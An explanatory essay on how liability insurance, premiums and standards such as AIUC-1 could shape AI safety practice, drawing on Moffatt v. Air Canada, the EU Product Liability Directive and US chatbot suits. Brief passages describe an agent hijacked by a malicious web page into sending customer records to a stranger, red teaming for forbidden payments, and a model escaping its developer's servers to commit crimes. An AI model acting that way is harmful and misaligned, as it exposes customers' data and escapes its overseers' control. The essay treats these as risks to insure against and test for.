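# How Liability Insurance Shapes AI Safety Practice: Insurers' Standards, Market Power and Access for Smaller Developers

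## Who pays when AI causes harm, and how liability insurance works

Liability insurance covers what a policyholder owes others for harm it caused, and usually its legal costs, up to a ceiling called the policy limit. In return, the policyholder pays a premium. Firms that build AI models or products (developers) and firms that use them (deployers) both buy this insurance. Before selling a policy, an insurer decides whether to accept the applicant, on what conditions and at what price, a process called underwriting. If the conditions include safety measures, and customers or investors will not deal with an uninsured firm, the firm in effect has to adopt those measures even if no law requires them.

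Scholars disagree about how often such rules reduce harm. Trout (2025) reports in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that some insurers have enforced safety codes and paid for safety research, while others have cut prices to win customers or encouraged policyholders to comply superficially and hide information. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance but did not fund the article. On either view, insurers can influence only firms that expect to pay for the harm they cause.

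### The Air Canada chatbot

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that a passenger who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. This was wrong. A page on the same website, which the reply linked to, ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought two flights for C$1,630.36 and applied for the reduction but did not get it. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued that it could not be liable for information from a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this "a remarkable submission". He found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate, and that a customer had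 no reason to check one page against another. He ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages, with the rest for interest and fees.

The airline, as the chatbot's deployer, therefore had to pay first. The decision doesn't identify the chatbot's supplier or mention insurance, and no airline would file an insurance claim over $812. Suppose instead that the chatbot had given the same advice to 10,000 passengers and each had lost $650.88, so that the airline owed about $6.5 million. The airline would first try to recover the money from the developer that supplied the chatbot. Whether the developer had to pay would depend on the contract between them, and a developer with bargaining power may well have capped its liability.

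Suppose the contract leaves the whole loss with the airline. Under its policy, the airline pays the first $500,000 (the deductible) and the insurer pays the next $5 million. The airline also pays the last $1 million, which is above the policy limit. The insurer has bought cover from a reinsurer, a company that insures insurers, for anything over $2 million from a single event. The reinsurer therefore pays $3 million, the insurer $2 million and the airline $1.5 million. If the contract had put the loss on the developer, the developer's insurer would have faced the claim. The airline's insurer might also have paid first and then sued the developer, because an insurer that has paid a claim can usually take over its policyholder's right to sue others.

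### The firms and bodies in the market

The insurer promises to pay and holds the capital to do so. A broker, such as Aon, works for the buyer by describing the risk to insurers, collecting offers and helping to press claims. A managing general agent (MGA) designs and underwrites policies using an insurer's capital, which suits a new field where the specialists and the capital are in different firms. The reinsurer never deals with the airline, but it affects what the airline can buy, because an insurer that cannot pass on the top layer of a risk may have to offer lower limits or no cover.

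Few insurers draft their policies from scratch. The Insurance Services Office in the United States and the Lloyd's Market Association in London publish model clauses, and a new definition or exclusion (a clause removing a kind of loss from cover) can reach many policies once insurers adopt it. Regulators license insurers and check that they hold enough capital to meet claims. In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority supervises insurers' finances. In the United States, state commissioners regulate insurers and coordinate through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners. Many states also require insurers to file their policy wording and prices.

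### Which policy pays

Most firms do not hold a policy labelled "AI". They hold several older kinds, each for a different sort of loss.

| Policy | What the insurer pays for | An AI loss that could fall under it |
|---|---|---|
| General liability | Injury to other people and damage to their property, often including harm from the policyholder's products | A warehouse robot's software steers it into a visitor |
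| Professional liability (also "errors and omissions") | Financial loss that clients suffer through faulty services or advice | An accountant files a wrong tax return that an AI tool drafted |
| Cyber | Data breaches and attacks on computer systems: the policyholder's own costs and other people's claims | An AI agent with access to customer records sends them to an attacker |
| Directors' and officers' liability | Claims against managers for how they ran the company | Shareholders sue over inflated statements about the firm's AI |

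Moffatt lost money but suffered no injury, so a general liability insurer would normally refuse the claim. A professional liability policy is more likely to cover it, but these policies often exclude refunds of the policyholder's own charges, and an insurer could argue that repaying part of an air fare is such a refund. Disputes like this are common when old policy wording is applied to a new kind of loss.

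Silent cover is cover for AI losses under a policy that never mentions AI. Affirmative cover names AI losses expressly, and the insurer prices for them. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) write that the vast majority of the risk from AI agents (systems that plan and act with little or no human oversight) falls under silent cover in cyber, professional and general liability policies. They urge regulators to consider telling insurers to end silent cover by a set date. Several of them work for firms that would sell affirmative cover, including Trout's employer and the insurers Generali and QBE, but they are right on their main point, that an insurer cannot have charged for AI risk it never asked an applicant about. Some insurers have begun to exclude AI losses instead of covering them.

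### Four problems for any insurer

Moral hazard is the reduced incentive to take care when someone else bears the loss. For example, a deployer with full cover might skip chatbot testing that it would have paid for without insurance. Trout notes that the problem grows with the policy limit. Deductibles exist partly to limit moral hazard, since they leave the policyholder to bear some of the loss.

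Adverse selection is the tendency of the riskiest applicants to buy cover when the insurer cannot tell them apart from safer ones. If every chatbot costs the same to insure, firms with untested ones get a bargain and careful firms drop out. Claims then rise, and the insurer has to charge the remaining firms more. Some evidence suggests that insurers have trouble telling AI users apart. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly half of underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately, and another in which only one business in five reported a mature model for governing autonomous agents. The surveys covered different people and different questions, so the gap between their results is at most suggestive.

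A firm is judgment-proof if it has too few assets to pay the damages it could owe. If a start-up with $10 million causes $100 million of harm, it goes bankrupt and loses $10 million, and its victims bear the other $90 million. The threat of a lawsuit therefore reflects only a tenth of the harm the firm might do.

Accumulation risk is the chance that one cause produces losses for many policyholders at once, as when a faulty update to one AI model makes thousands of firms' chatbots give the same wrong advice on the same day. Ordinary insurance relies on losses that occur independently. If an insurer has 10,000 policyholders, each with an independent 1% chance of a claim in a given year, it can expect about 100 claims and will rarely see fewer than 70 or more than 130. If all the policyholders depend on one shared component with a 1% chance of failing each year, the average is still 100 claims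 a year, but the insurer sees none in 99 years out of 100 and 10,000 in the other. AI is close to the second case. According to Trout and colleagues, three companies supply the foundation models (general-purpose models on which other firms build products) behind more than 80% of deployments.

### Fault, defect and the demand for cover

How much a firm will pay for liability insurance depends on what it expects to owe without it, which depends on the legal rule. Under negligence, a firm owes damages only if it failed to take reasonable care. Moffatt, for example, had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that it carelessly gave misleading information, and that relying on this information caused a loss. Under strict liability, a firm pays for the harm however careful it was. Product liability holds manufacturers responsible for harm from defective products. It is strict in that the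 claimant must prove a defect but not carelessness. For design defects, however, many American courts ask whether a reasonable alternative design existed, which makes the test close to negligence.

A deployer that has taken every sensible precaution might still have a 1% chance each year of causing $10 million of harm. Under strict liability, it would pay an average of $100,000 a year in damages. Under a negligence rule, it would owe nothing if courts made no mistakes, and it would buy insurance mainly against staff lapses, mistaken verdicts and legal fees. Stricter rules therefore raise demand for insurance, as do rules that make claims easier to prove. A claimant who cannot find out why a model behaved as it did may lose under any rule, and a firm that expects claimants to lose has little reason to buy liability insurance.

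Judgment-proof firms, which cannot pay for all the harm they might cause, have less reason to insure. A start-up with $10 million and a 1% yearly chance of causing $100 million of harm would have to pay at least $1 million a year for full cover, because that is what the insurer would pay out on average. Without insurance, its owners would lose an average of $100,000 a year, because they cannot lose more than the $10 million. A purely self-interested owner would therefore stay uninsured, which is one of the main arguments for compulsory insurance.

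### The law in December 2026

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive 2024/2853* (2024), replaces one from 1985 and applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The text as first published said 9 December, which the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected in May. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that older products stay under the old rules, but a substantial modification or update after 8 December 2026 may bring them under the new ones. Because developers revise AI products every few months, this could shorten the transition considerably.

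The largest change is that software now counts as a product. According to Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, a guide for small Austrian businesses, this applies whether the software runs on a customer's machine, inside a device or in the cloud, and providers of AI systems count as manufacturers. Free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a business is exempt. A manufacturer can be liable for a faulty update, or for failing to supply a security update, for as long as it controls the software. A firm can also be liable as a manufacturer if it substantially modifies another firm's product outside the original maker's control and then offers it again. A small company that retrains someone else's foundation model and sells the result may therefore have taken on a manufacturer's liability, though courts have not yet decided how much retraining that requires.

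The Directive also makes claims easier to prove. Courts must be able to order a defendant to disclose evidence in understandable form, and they may presume a defect, or its causal link to the harm, where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey from about August, describes both rules and advises companies to recheck their product, cyber and professional cover. Another law firm, Covington (2025), expects more claims, partly because recoverable damage now includes psychological harm and property damage of any amount. Both firms sell advice on the subject, but easier proof and a broader range of recoverable damage seem unlikely to lead to fewer claims.

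The Directive does not cover lost money. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand will be liable for harm to people even if it was not at fault, but not for money the agent loses. Moffatt's claim would therefore fail under the Directive, and a European passenger in the same position would have to rely on contract or negligence under national law.

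National parliaments have been slow to write the Directive's rules into law, which every member state must do by 9 December. Reed Smith counted three states that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft legislation, seven at an early stage and five, including Spain, with no known public progress. Germany has since finished too. According to Januschewsky, its parliament passed the act on 8 October and the government promulgated it on 27 October. Austria still had no government bill on 4 December. A directive binds states and does not by itself create duties between private parties, so in a country that misses the deadline, an injured person will sue under the old law. Judges must interpret that law in line with the Directive as far as the law's wording allows.

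A companion measure, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped people in Moffatt's position. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 to ease the burden of proof in fault-based claims over AI, and withdrew it in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. The European Parliament argued over the withdrawal again in October 2026. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members want liability legislation back, while the centre-right's Arba Kokalari answered that the AI Act, the EU's safety regulation for AI, already gives Europe a full rulebook. The AI Act sets duties and fines, but it does not give an injured person a claim for damages.

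In the United States, tort law belongs mainly to the states, and judges are applying rules that predate AI. Much depends on whether a chatbot counts as a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued over the suicide of her fourteen-year-old son, who had spent months talking to a companion chatbot. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let the main claims proceed. The judge treated the app as a product for the claims about its design, and declined at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech. The ruling only allowed the case to continue, and it binds no other court. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, before trial. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in a California court in August 2025, the parents of a sixteen-year-old claim both strict product liability, for defective design and failure to warn, and negligence on the same facts. Seven more suits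 against OpenAI followed in California that November, four of them over deaths.

Trout and colleagues see the shift from invented refund policies in 2022 to wrongful-death suits in 2025 and 2026 as a sign that the worst AI losses are growing. The wrongful-death claims also fall under a different type of insurance, because death is a bodily injury, which general liability insurers handle. Many of these insurers set their prices without asking whether the policyholder ran a chatbot.

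## How premiums and policy conditions change what a developer does

An insurer that does ask about AI can use the answers to set a price, impose a condition or turn the applicant away. Whether this makes the applicant more careful depends on the sums at stake. Suppose a developer has $50 million in assets and a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing a $5 billion loss, for which courts would hold it fully liable. It could halve that chance by spending $1 million a year on a precaution, such as longer testing before each release.

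Over many years, the loss averages $5 million a year without the precaution and $2.5 million with it. The precaution therefore saves society $2.5 million a year and costs $1 million. But the developer is judgment-proof. It has only $50 million to lose, so its own loss averages $50,000 a year, and the precaution saves it only $25,000. If it cares only about money, it will not take the precaution. Trout reports strong evidence of this effect from studies of environmental liability. He also mentions a small effect in the other direction, which the economist T. Randolph Beard described in 1990. Victims cannot take money that a firm has already spent on care, so care costs a judgment-proof firm slightly less than it appears to. For this developer, the difference is $500 a year.

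### The insurer's tools

In *Outsourcing Regulation*, the law professors Ben-Shahar and Logue (2012) give a widely cited list of what insurers can do about risky conduct. They argue that insurers can sometimes regulate it better than government agencies, because insurers have more data and lose business to competitors if they use it badly. Baker and Swedloff (2012), in *Regulation by Liability Insurance*, sort much the same practices into seven categories.

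The insurer's influence starts with the application form. Some insurers check the answers in person, for instance by surveying a site before covering it for pollution. For AI agents, Trout and colleagues suggest asking whether the agent deals with customers, whether it recommends actions or carries them out, how closely people supervise it, and who in the firm is responsible for AI risk. They also suggest checking whether that person knows basic safeguards such as the "rule of two", which allows an agent to do at most two of three risky things: read untrusted input, see private data, and either communicate with the outside world or make important changes inside the firm. An agent that does all three could read a malicious web page and follow its instructions to send customer records to a stranger. The insurer can refuse an applicant whose answers are bad enough, which does the most harm when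 the applicant's customers require insurance.

Insurers can vary the premium they quote to applicants that pass according to the precautions those applicants take. In a shorter version of their article for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Ben-Shahar and Logue compare such premiums to a tax on risk. A regulator has to decide whether every firm must install a safeguard, whereas an insurer can charge more to firms without it and let them choose. The firms that install it are then those for which it costs little relative to its benefits. One of their examples is Lojack, a transmitter that helps to recover stolen cars and also deters thieves from stealing other people's cars. Buyers get nothing for that wider benefit, but car insurers often took 20% off their premiums for fitting the device.

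Insurers also raise premiums after claims. This works for drivers and factories, which have enough accidents for insurers to tell which ones are careful. It is little use against rare disasters, because a developer with a 1-in-1,000 chance of disaster each year has a 99% chance of a clean record after ten years, and precautions would barely change that figure.

Deductibles have the same weakness. If a developer's customer-service agent leads to twenty claims a year, a $5,000 deductible on each costs the developer $100,000, which gives it a reason to reduce them. But for the $5 billion accident, even a $50 million deductible, equal to everything the developer owns, makes the precaution worth only $25,000 to it, the same as with no insurance. The legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz object that a deductible is the part of the loss that nobody has insured, and so hardly a tool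 of insurance. Trout concedes that they have a point but answers that even small deductibles can change behaviour disproportionately.

Insurers make some precautions a condition of the policy, so a company without them cannot get cover or may lose it. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, notes that cyber insurers now agree on requiring certain controls, such as multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login). Someone has to check that policyholders meet these conditions, and a yearly questionnaire is a poor way to check an AI product that changes every month.

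Car insurers have dealt with a similar problem by fitting devices that record how people drive. In an American study that Trout cites, drivers who volunteered for this were already safer than others, and became a further 30% safer once monitored. Trout and colleagues want AI insurers to get comparable data from foundation model suppliers. A supplier can see which version of the model a policyholder runs, whether the policyholder has turned off the content filter, how often the supplier's safeguards block the policyholder's requests, and which tools its agents use. Many policyholders may not want an insurer to see so much about how their business works.

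Insurers also give safety advice. Product liability insurers review designs, quality controls and warnings, and pollution insurers send engineers to look at landfills. An insurer has seen many firms' accidents, so it often knows better than the policyholder how much a precaution is worth. The law may discourage insurers from giving this advice, though, because courts can hold them liable for the safety services they take on.

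After an accident, the insurer investigates before it pays. If it finds that the policyholder misstated something important on the application, it can cancel the policy and refuse the claim. Ben-Shahar and Logue defend this as a cheap way to keep applicants honest, since the insurer has to check closely only the forms of those who later claim. They accept that an insurer might deliberately ask vague questions so that it has an excuse to refuse claims later. In liability insurance, refusal also hurts the accident's victims. If a developer with $50 million causes a $5 billion accident and the insurer cancels its policy, the victims have only that $50 million to share. For AI claims, the evidence may be hard to reconstruct. Trout and colleagues would require policyholders to log an agent's inputs, outputs and tool use, because otherwise the insurer has little besides the policyholder's own account.

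Finally, insurers pay for safety research and lobby for stricter rules. American car insurers run an institute that crash-tests cars, and they campaigned for compulsory airbags. A single driver would never fund a crash test, but an insurer with millions of policyholders recovers much of the expense because claims fall.

Insurers do not always want less risk. Once an insurer has collected a premium, it keeps whatever it saves by preventing a loss, and lower risk lets it attract customers with cheaper cover. Over decades, however, lower risk reduces demand for insurance. Some scholars argue that insurers deliberately let risks grow to protect that demand, though Trout notes that others dispute this.

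### Moral hazard against insurer effort

Whether these tools reduce harm overall depends on how careful the developer would have been without insurance. Trout starts his model from an ideal firm that is rational, well informed and able to pay for any harm it does. If the developer in the example had $6 billion in assets, it would be such a firm and would spend $1 million to save itself $2.5 million. Insurance could only weaken its reasons to do so. Insurers can therefore improve the outcome only where something already stops firms from taking enough care, which Trout calls a background distortion.

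The best-studied reason developers take too little care is that they can be judgment-proof, meaning they couldn't pay for all the harm they might cause. Trout finds several other reasons among the leading AI developers. They are racing for market share, which rewards new capabilities over safety. Safety research costs money up front, and competitors can copy the results. One disaster could turn the public against every developer, as the Three Mile Island accident did with nuclear power, so each would like the others to pay for preventing it. Founders tend to be optimists, and the one who moves fastest may have underestimated the danger most. Customers correct some of this by avoiding unsafe products, but people who don't use the product can't do this. Trout therefore sees the most room for insurers to improve safety in large accidents that harm third parties, such as a model that escapes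 from its developer's servers during testing and commits crimes online.

Insurance adds moral hazard to these distortions, but insurers also try to reduce losses. The net regulatory effect is the harm those efforts prevent minus the harm the moral hazard causes. If it is negative, insurance increases harm overall.

Trout puts no numbers on the model, but the example can supply some. The developer's incentive is the amount that the precaution saves it each year, which it compares with the $1 million cost. Leaving out the insurer's own costs and profit, four arrangements give these results:

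| Arrangement | Premium without the precaution | Premium with it | What the precaution saves the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No insurance | – | – | $25,000 |
| Full cover, premium matched to risk | $5 million | $2.5 million | $2.5 million |
| $300 million limit, premium matched to risk | $300,000 | $150,000 | $150,000 in premium, plus $25,000 |
| Full cover, premium based on revenue | $5 million | $5 million | Nothing |

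Only full cover with a premium matched to risk makes the precaution worth $1 million. The developer then pays every year for the risk of an unlikely disaster, even though most of the harm would fall on other people. The premium also gives the developer a reason not to sell a product that brings in less than it costs to insure. But a self-interested developer, like other judgment-proof firms, would buy full cover only if a legislature or its customers insisted.

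With a $300 million limit, the insurer has less at stake, so the precaution saves the developer only $150,000 in premium. The developer also keeps its original $25,000 incentive, because an accident this large would exhaust the policy and still bankrupt the developer. The total of $175,000 is seven times what the uninsured developer would save, but less than a fifth of the precaution's cost. The precaution would pay for itself only if the limit were at least $1.95 billion. By comparison, owners of American nuclear plants buy $500 million of private liability cover for each site, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's fact sheet *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*.

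If the insurer sets the premium by revenue alone, full cover removes the judgment-proof developer's $25,000 incentive to take the precaution, and the premium does not replace it. This is pure moral hazard, although the developer had little incentive to begin with. The same policy would do far more damage at the $6 billion firm, which would have taken the precaution without insurance but would no longer have a financial reason to.

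Trout partly defends crude premiums. Revenue roughly tracks how much AI a firm deploys, so a revenue-based premium discourages rapid expansion even if it doesn't reflect how careful the firm is, and the industry as a whole gains a reason to show that its technology is safe. For any single developer, this incentive is weak. Suppose an insurer charges ten identical developers a common premium that reflects their combined risk. If one developer takes the precaution and the insurer accounts for it, all ten premiums fall by $250,000. The careful developer spends $1 million to save $250,000, while its nine competitors save a total of $2.25 million without taking the precaution.

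Insurers can also work to reduce liability instead of harm. Suppose that, for $200,000 a year, lawyers could halve the chance that victims of the $5 billion accident would win in court. Under full cover, this would cut the insurer's average payout by $2.5 million, as much as the precaution would, at a fifth of the price but without making anyone safer. Trout considers this the most serious way regulation by insurance can fail. It has happened in cyber insurance, where lawyers supplied by insurers have sometimes stopped investigators from sharing their findings with the hacked company, in case the findings became evidence of negligence. Trout wants liability rules to be clear and strict, because lawyers could then do less to reduce liability and safety measures would become the better investment.

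### How an insurer might price an AI product

Matching a premium to a developer's risk requires some way to estimate that risk. Trout and colleagues offer a simplified formula:

Premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system features × sector × accumulation loading) ÷ (1 − profit margin)

Suppose the same developer also sells banks a customer-service agent that can make small payments, and wants to insure it against everyday claims. At first the agent pays customers without asking anyone. The developer then adds a safeguard: a member of staff has to approve each payment. With invented but plausible figures, the calculation looks like this:

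| Term | Meaning | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | Average cost of a claim | $25,000 | $25,000 |
| Probability | Chance of a claim per conversation | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Exposure | Conversations per year | 2 million | 2 million |
| System features | Adjustment for design and safeguards | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Sector | Adjustment for the industry that uses it | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Accumulation loading | Extra charge for losses that could hit many policyholders at once | 1.2 | 1.2 |
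| Profit margin | Share of the premium that does not go towards losses | 40% | 40% |
| **Premium** | | **$1,500,000** | **$1,125,000** |

Severity, probability and exposure together give the expected loss, which here is twenty claims of $25,000, or $500,000 a year. Insurers often estimate exposure from a company's size or revenue. Trout and colleagues would prefer to measure use directly, for example by the number of requests sent to the model, so that a firm with one little-used internal tool pays less than a firm of the same size with agents in every department.

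The next three terms scale the expected loss up or down. The system-features term covers design choices that probably affect risk, though nobody can say exactly how much. For example, some defences against malicious instructions separate trusted commands from untrusted data by design and give firm guarantees, while others try to recognise attacks and miss the clever ones. An insurer must take care not to count a safeguard twice, once in this term and again in a lower probability after new tests. The sector term is above 1 for a bank because a mistake there can bring in regulators and large claims, whereas the same mistake in a shop's stockroom usually would not.

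Accumulation loading is the hardest part of a premium to estimate. Trout and colleagues believe accumulation risk from AI is low for now, or that insurers can manage it with exclusions, but they expect it to grow. A deployer can do little to reduce this loading except change its model supplier.

In the example, the three adjustments multiply the expected loss by 1.8, to $900,000, and dividing by 0.6 gives a premium of $1.5 million. The last term of the formula covers only profit, but insurers also have to pay staff and brokers, so the 40% here includes those costs. On these figures, half of the premium goes to claims, within the 40% to 60% that Trout gives as insurers' usual target.

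Once staff approve the payments, the premium falls by a quarter, or $375,000, while expected claims fall by only $187,500. The premium falls by twice as much because the formula also reduces the insurer's costs and profit in proportion to expected claims. A real insurer's office costs would stay the same, so it might cut the premium by less.

### Tests in place of claims records

Of the first three figures, the probability is the least certain. Car insurers can estimate it from millions of past accidents, but AI insurers have few claims to go on, and many of those involve models that developers have since replaced. Trout and colleagues propose that AI insurers use tests instead. In a performance test, testers run the product through the kind of work it will do and count how often it fails, which gives the insurer a rough probability. In red teaming, they attack the product to see how much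 damage they can make it do, such as leaking customer records or making forbidden payments. This shows the insurer how bad a claim could get. For the average cost of a claim, insurers can often look at similar cases without AI, since a data breach costs much the same whether a person or an agent caused it.

Tests also let the insurer judge the product as it is now. Two products built on the same foundation model can fail at very different rates because of the data and safeguards each firm has added, and an industry average would hide the difference. Trout and colleagues recommend repeating the tests regularly and say some standards already require them every quarter. Trout's employer runs one of those standards, so it would gain if insurers took this advice.

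An insurer can realistically test for everyday failures. To be 95% confident that a product fails less than once in 100,000 conversations, it needs about 300,000 test conversations without a failure, which software can run automatically. The result is reliable only if the test conversations resemble real ones, and real customers will try things that no tester thought of. The insurer also has to guess how many failures will lead to lawsuits, because most people who get a wrong answer from a chatbot never sue.

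A red team might discover a way to cause the $5 billion accident, and the developer could then fix the flaw, but the insurer still would not know whether the remaining yearly chance was 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000. Full cover should cost $5 million a year before expenses at 1 in 1,000 and $500,000 at 1 in 10,000.

Insurers have priced rare disasters on thin evidence before. American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of private insurers that covers US nuclear plants, inspects each site and calculates an Engineering Rating Factor, which can add a surcharge to the premium. According to Trout, the factor correlates with the nuclear regulator's reports and with an industry safety index that is usually private. A 1981 study calculated that nuclear insurers' premiums implied one serious accident in roughly every 400 years of running a reactor, whereas a 1975 government report had estimated one in every 20,000.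 A 1992 review of actual events showed that the insurers' figure was closer.

Trout concludes that insurers price a catastrophe fairly well once they know it is possible. They have done badly with dangers they had not considered. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, for example, most American commercial policies covered terrorism at no extra charge. The nuclear result may also slightly overstate insurers' skill. Insurers add a margin when they are unsure, so even an insurer with no idea of the true accident rate would have set premiums that looked pessimistic. The study appeared two years after Three Mile Island, and premiums set after that accident would have reflected it. Reactor designs also stay the same for decades, which gives inspectors time to learn what matters.

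### Whether a discount pays for a safeguard

*The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, an article from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a virtuous circle in which companies adopt safeguards "in pursuit of lower insurance premiums". A company will do this only if the discount is larger than the cost of the safeguard, or if it has other reasons to want the safeguard.

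In comparable fields, safety can lower premiums substantially. In *Insurance and the public–private management of risk*, Trout and colleagues, citing Gudgel (2023), write that nuclear insurers' premiums differ by up to about 40% depending on engineering safety reports. They put cyber insurance discounts at up to 25% for firms with strong security, such as multi-factor authentication, software that detects intruders on staff computers, and reliable backups. The nuclear figure is a difference between plants, so a plant that is already fairly safe could not get the full reduction by improving.

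Discounts of this size would more than cover the cost of having staff approve the customer-service agent's payments. If one conversation in a hundred leads to a payment, staff have to approve 20,000 payments a year, which costs $100,000 at $5 each. A 25% discount on the $1.5 million premium saves $375,000, and a 40% discount saves $600,000. A small firm that pays $20,000 for its policy would save between $5,000 and $8,000. That might persuade it to turn on a content filter that its model supplier already provides, but it would not pay for much red teaming.

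The discounts are much smaller than the $1 million cost of the precaution. The policy with a $300 million limit costs $300,000 before expenses, so a 25% discount saves the developer $75,000 and a 40% discount saves $120,000. Doubling the premium to allow for the insurer's costs and profit raises these savings to only $150,000 and $240,000. For the discount to cover the precaution, the premium would have to be at least $2.5 million with a 40% discount, or at least $4 million with a 25% discount. The $5 million premium for full cover would be high enough, but the largest limits that Trout and colleagues found on dedicated AI policies were $50 million.

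Premium discounts therefore work best for failures that are frequent and easy to measure, whereas Trout expects insurers to do the most good against catastrophes. He argues that an insurer that could lose a great deal of money on a single accident cannot wait for claims data, so it has to invest in modelling, inspections and safety requirements beforehand. The nuclear insurers' inspections support this, but his argument depends on coverage limits many times higher than those AI insurers now offer.

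An insurer with a low limit can still get a developer to take the $1 million precaution by making it a condition of cover. If customers who demand proof of insurance bring the developer $3 million a year in profit, the developer will pay for the precaution to keep them. But other insurers may not require it. With the condition, the developer spends $1.15 million a year: $1 million on the precaution and $150,000 on the $300 million policy. A competing insurer without the condition would charge $300,000 for the same limit, so the developer would save $850,000 a year by switching. The condition will last only if the developer's customers reject the cheaper policy or other insurers impose the same requirement.

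## How an insurer's checklist becomes an industry standard

A shared standard stops developers from switching insurers to avoid a costly precaution, because they face the same requirement from every insurer. It also saves each underwriter from having to write its own questions, work out what the answers mean and find someone to check them. Trout and colleagues argue that insurers can leave much of this work to a standards body and its auditors.

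An underwriter who has seen a bank's AI customer-service agent pay a fraudster may ask the next applicant whether staff approve the agent's payments. If enough underwriters ask, a standards body can turn the question into a written requirement, and auditors can certify the developers that meet it. Banks can then require the certificate in their contracts, even from developers that never wanted insurance. After an accident, a claimant's lawyer can ask why the developer left out a safeguard that its competitors had. A legislature that wants a rule on AI payments can copy the requirement or refer to the standard by name. None of these steps is automatic, and many private rules never become law, though insurers' rules on electrical wiring did.

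### Electrical fires and the wiring code

In 1894 American property insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories (UL) to test electrical equipment, because they were worried about the fires it caused. Two years later insurers helped set up the National Fire Protection Association (NFPA), partly because installers around Boston followed nine different rules for the size and spacing of sprinkler pipes. UL writes product standards, tests products against them and lets manufacturers put its mark on those that pass. The NFPA writes model codes, including the National Electrical Code, which has no legal force until a state or city adopts it.

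No general law required manufacturers to meet UL's standards. According to Trout and colleagues, insurers came to use UL's mark to decide whether to cover a product, and retailers and wholesale buyers came to look for it too. Codes later began to require that some products be listed by an approved testing body such as UL. Insurers no longer fund UL, but its standards are still influential.

The arc-fault circuit interrupter shows how long the process takes. This device cuts the power when it detects electricity jumping across damaged wiring, a fault that ordinary circuit breakers often miss. According to Trout and colleagues, UL investigated the technology in 1995 and introduced a standard for it, UL 1699, in late 1996. The 1999 edition of the National Electrical Code required the device, but only on bedroom circuits, and gave builders until January 2002 to comply. States adopted that edition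 at their own pace.

Engineers at the US Consumer Product Safety Commission estimated that these interrupters could prevent at least half of electrical fires. Home fires involving electrical failure fell from more than 63,000 in 1996 to about 46,000 in 2019, and Trout and colleagues present this as an example of standards saving lives. The interrupters can explain only part of that 27% fall, because the rule applied mainly to new wiring, most American homes predate it, and home fires from other causes also fell over the same period.

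Product standards and wiring codes don't make a fire brigade faster, so American insurers also use a rating schedule, a scoring system that turns inspection results into prices. The Insurance Services Office's Fire Suppression Rating Schedule gives a community up to 50 points for its fire department, 40 for its water supply and 10 for its handling of emergency calls, with a few extra for fire prevention. The total puts the community in a class from 1 (the best) to 10, and many home insurers charge less in the better classes. A town that lays new water mains can therefore reduce its residents' premiums.

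The same organisation grades how well towns enforce their building codes. It introduced the grading schedule in 1995, after Hurricane Andrew wrecked thousands of Florida homes and insurers blamed much of the damage on builders who ignored the code. Its graders look at which code a town has adopted, how it trains its inspectors, and how carefully they check plans and building sites.

A rating schedule can reward each improvement separately, unlike the UL mark, which a product either earns or does not. Trout and colleagues want risk modellers or advisory bodies to develop a schedule for AI agents. An underwriter might give a developer 15 points for having staff approve an agent's payments and 10 for keeping complete logs, then set the premium by the total. Choosing the points is difficult because the fire schedule draws on a century of fire losses, and nobody has comparable evidence on how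 much human approval of an agent's payments reduces risk.

### What AIUC-1 requires

The closest counterpart to UL for AI agents is Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC). It launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million from investors including Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic (Fortune, 2025). It planned to offer insurance, audits and certification together. It released its standard for AI agents, AIUC-1, the same year.

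AIUC develops and maintains the standard with advice from a consortium of companies. Intercom, which sells a customer-service agent, contributes to the standard and holds a certificate. It says the consortium started in November 2025 with more than 50 founding members. Resilient Cyber, a newsletter whose author belongs to the consortium, lists Salesforce, JP Morgan and Oracle among the members. Such companies know how agents fail, and the large buyers among them could later demand the certificate from their suppliers. The arrangement also lets some sellers influence rules that their competitors may have to meet, which raises questions of competition law.

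The release of 15 July 2026 accompanies AIUC's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a response to a consultation by the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the world's financial system. It contains 51 requirements in six domains:

| Domain | Requirements | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | 8 | Keep one customer's data from reaching another |
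| Security | 10 | Test whether attackers can manipulate the agent |
| Safety | 12 | Block offensive replies and high-risk advice |
| Reliability | 4 | Prevent invented answers and unauthorised actions |
| Accountability | 15 | Decide who must approve each important change to the system |
| Society | 2 | Guard against use of the agent for cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction |

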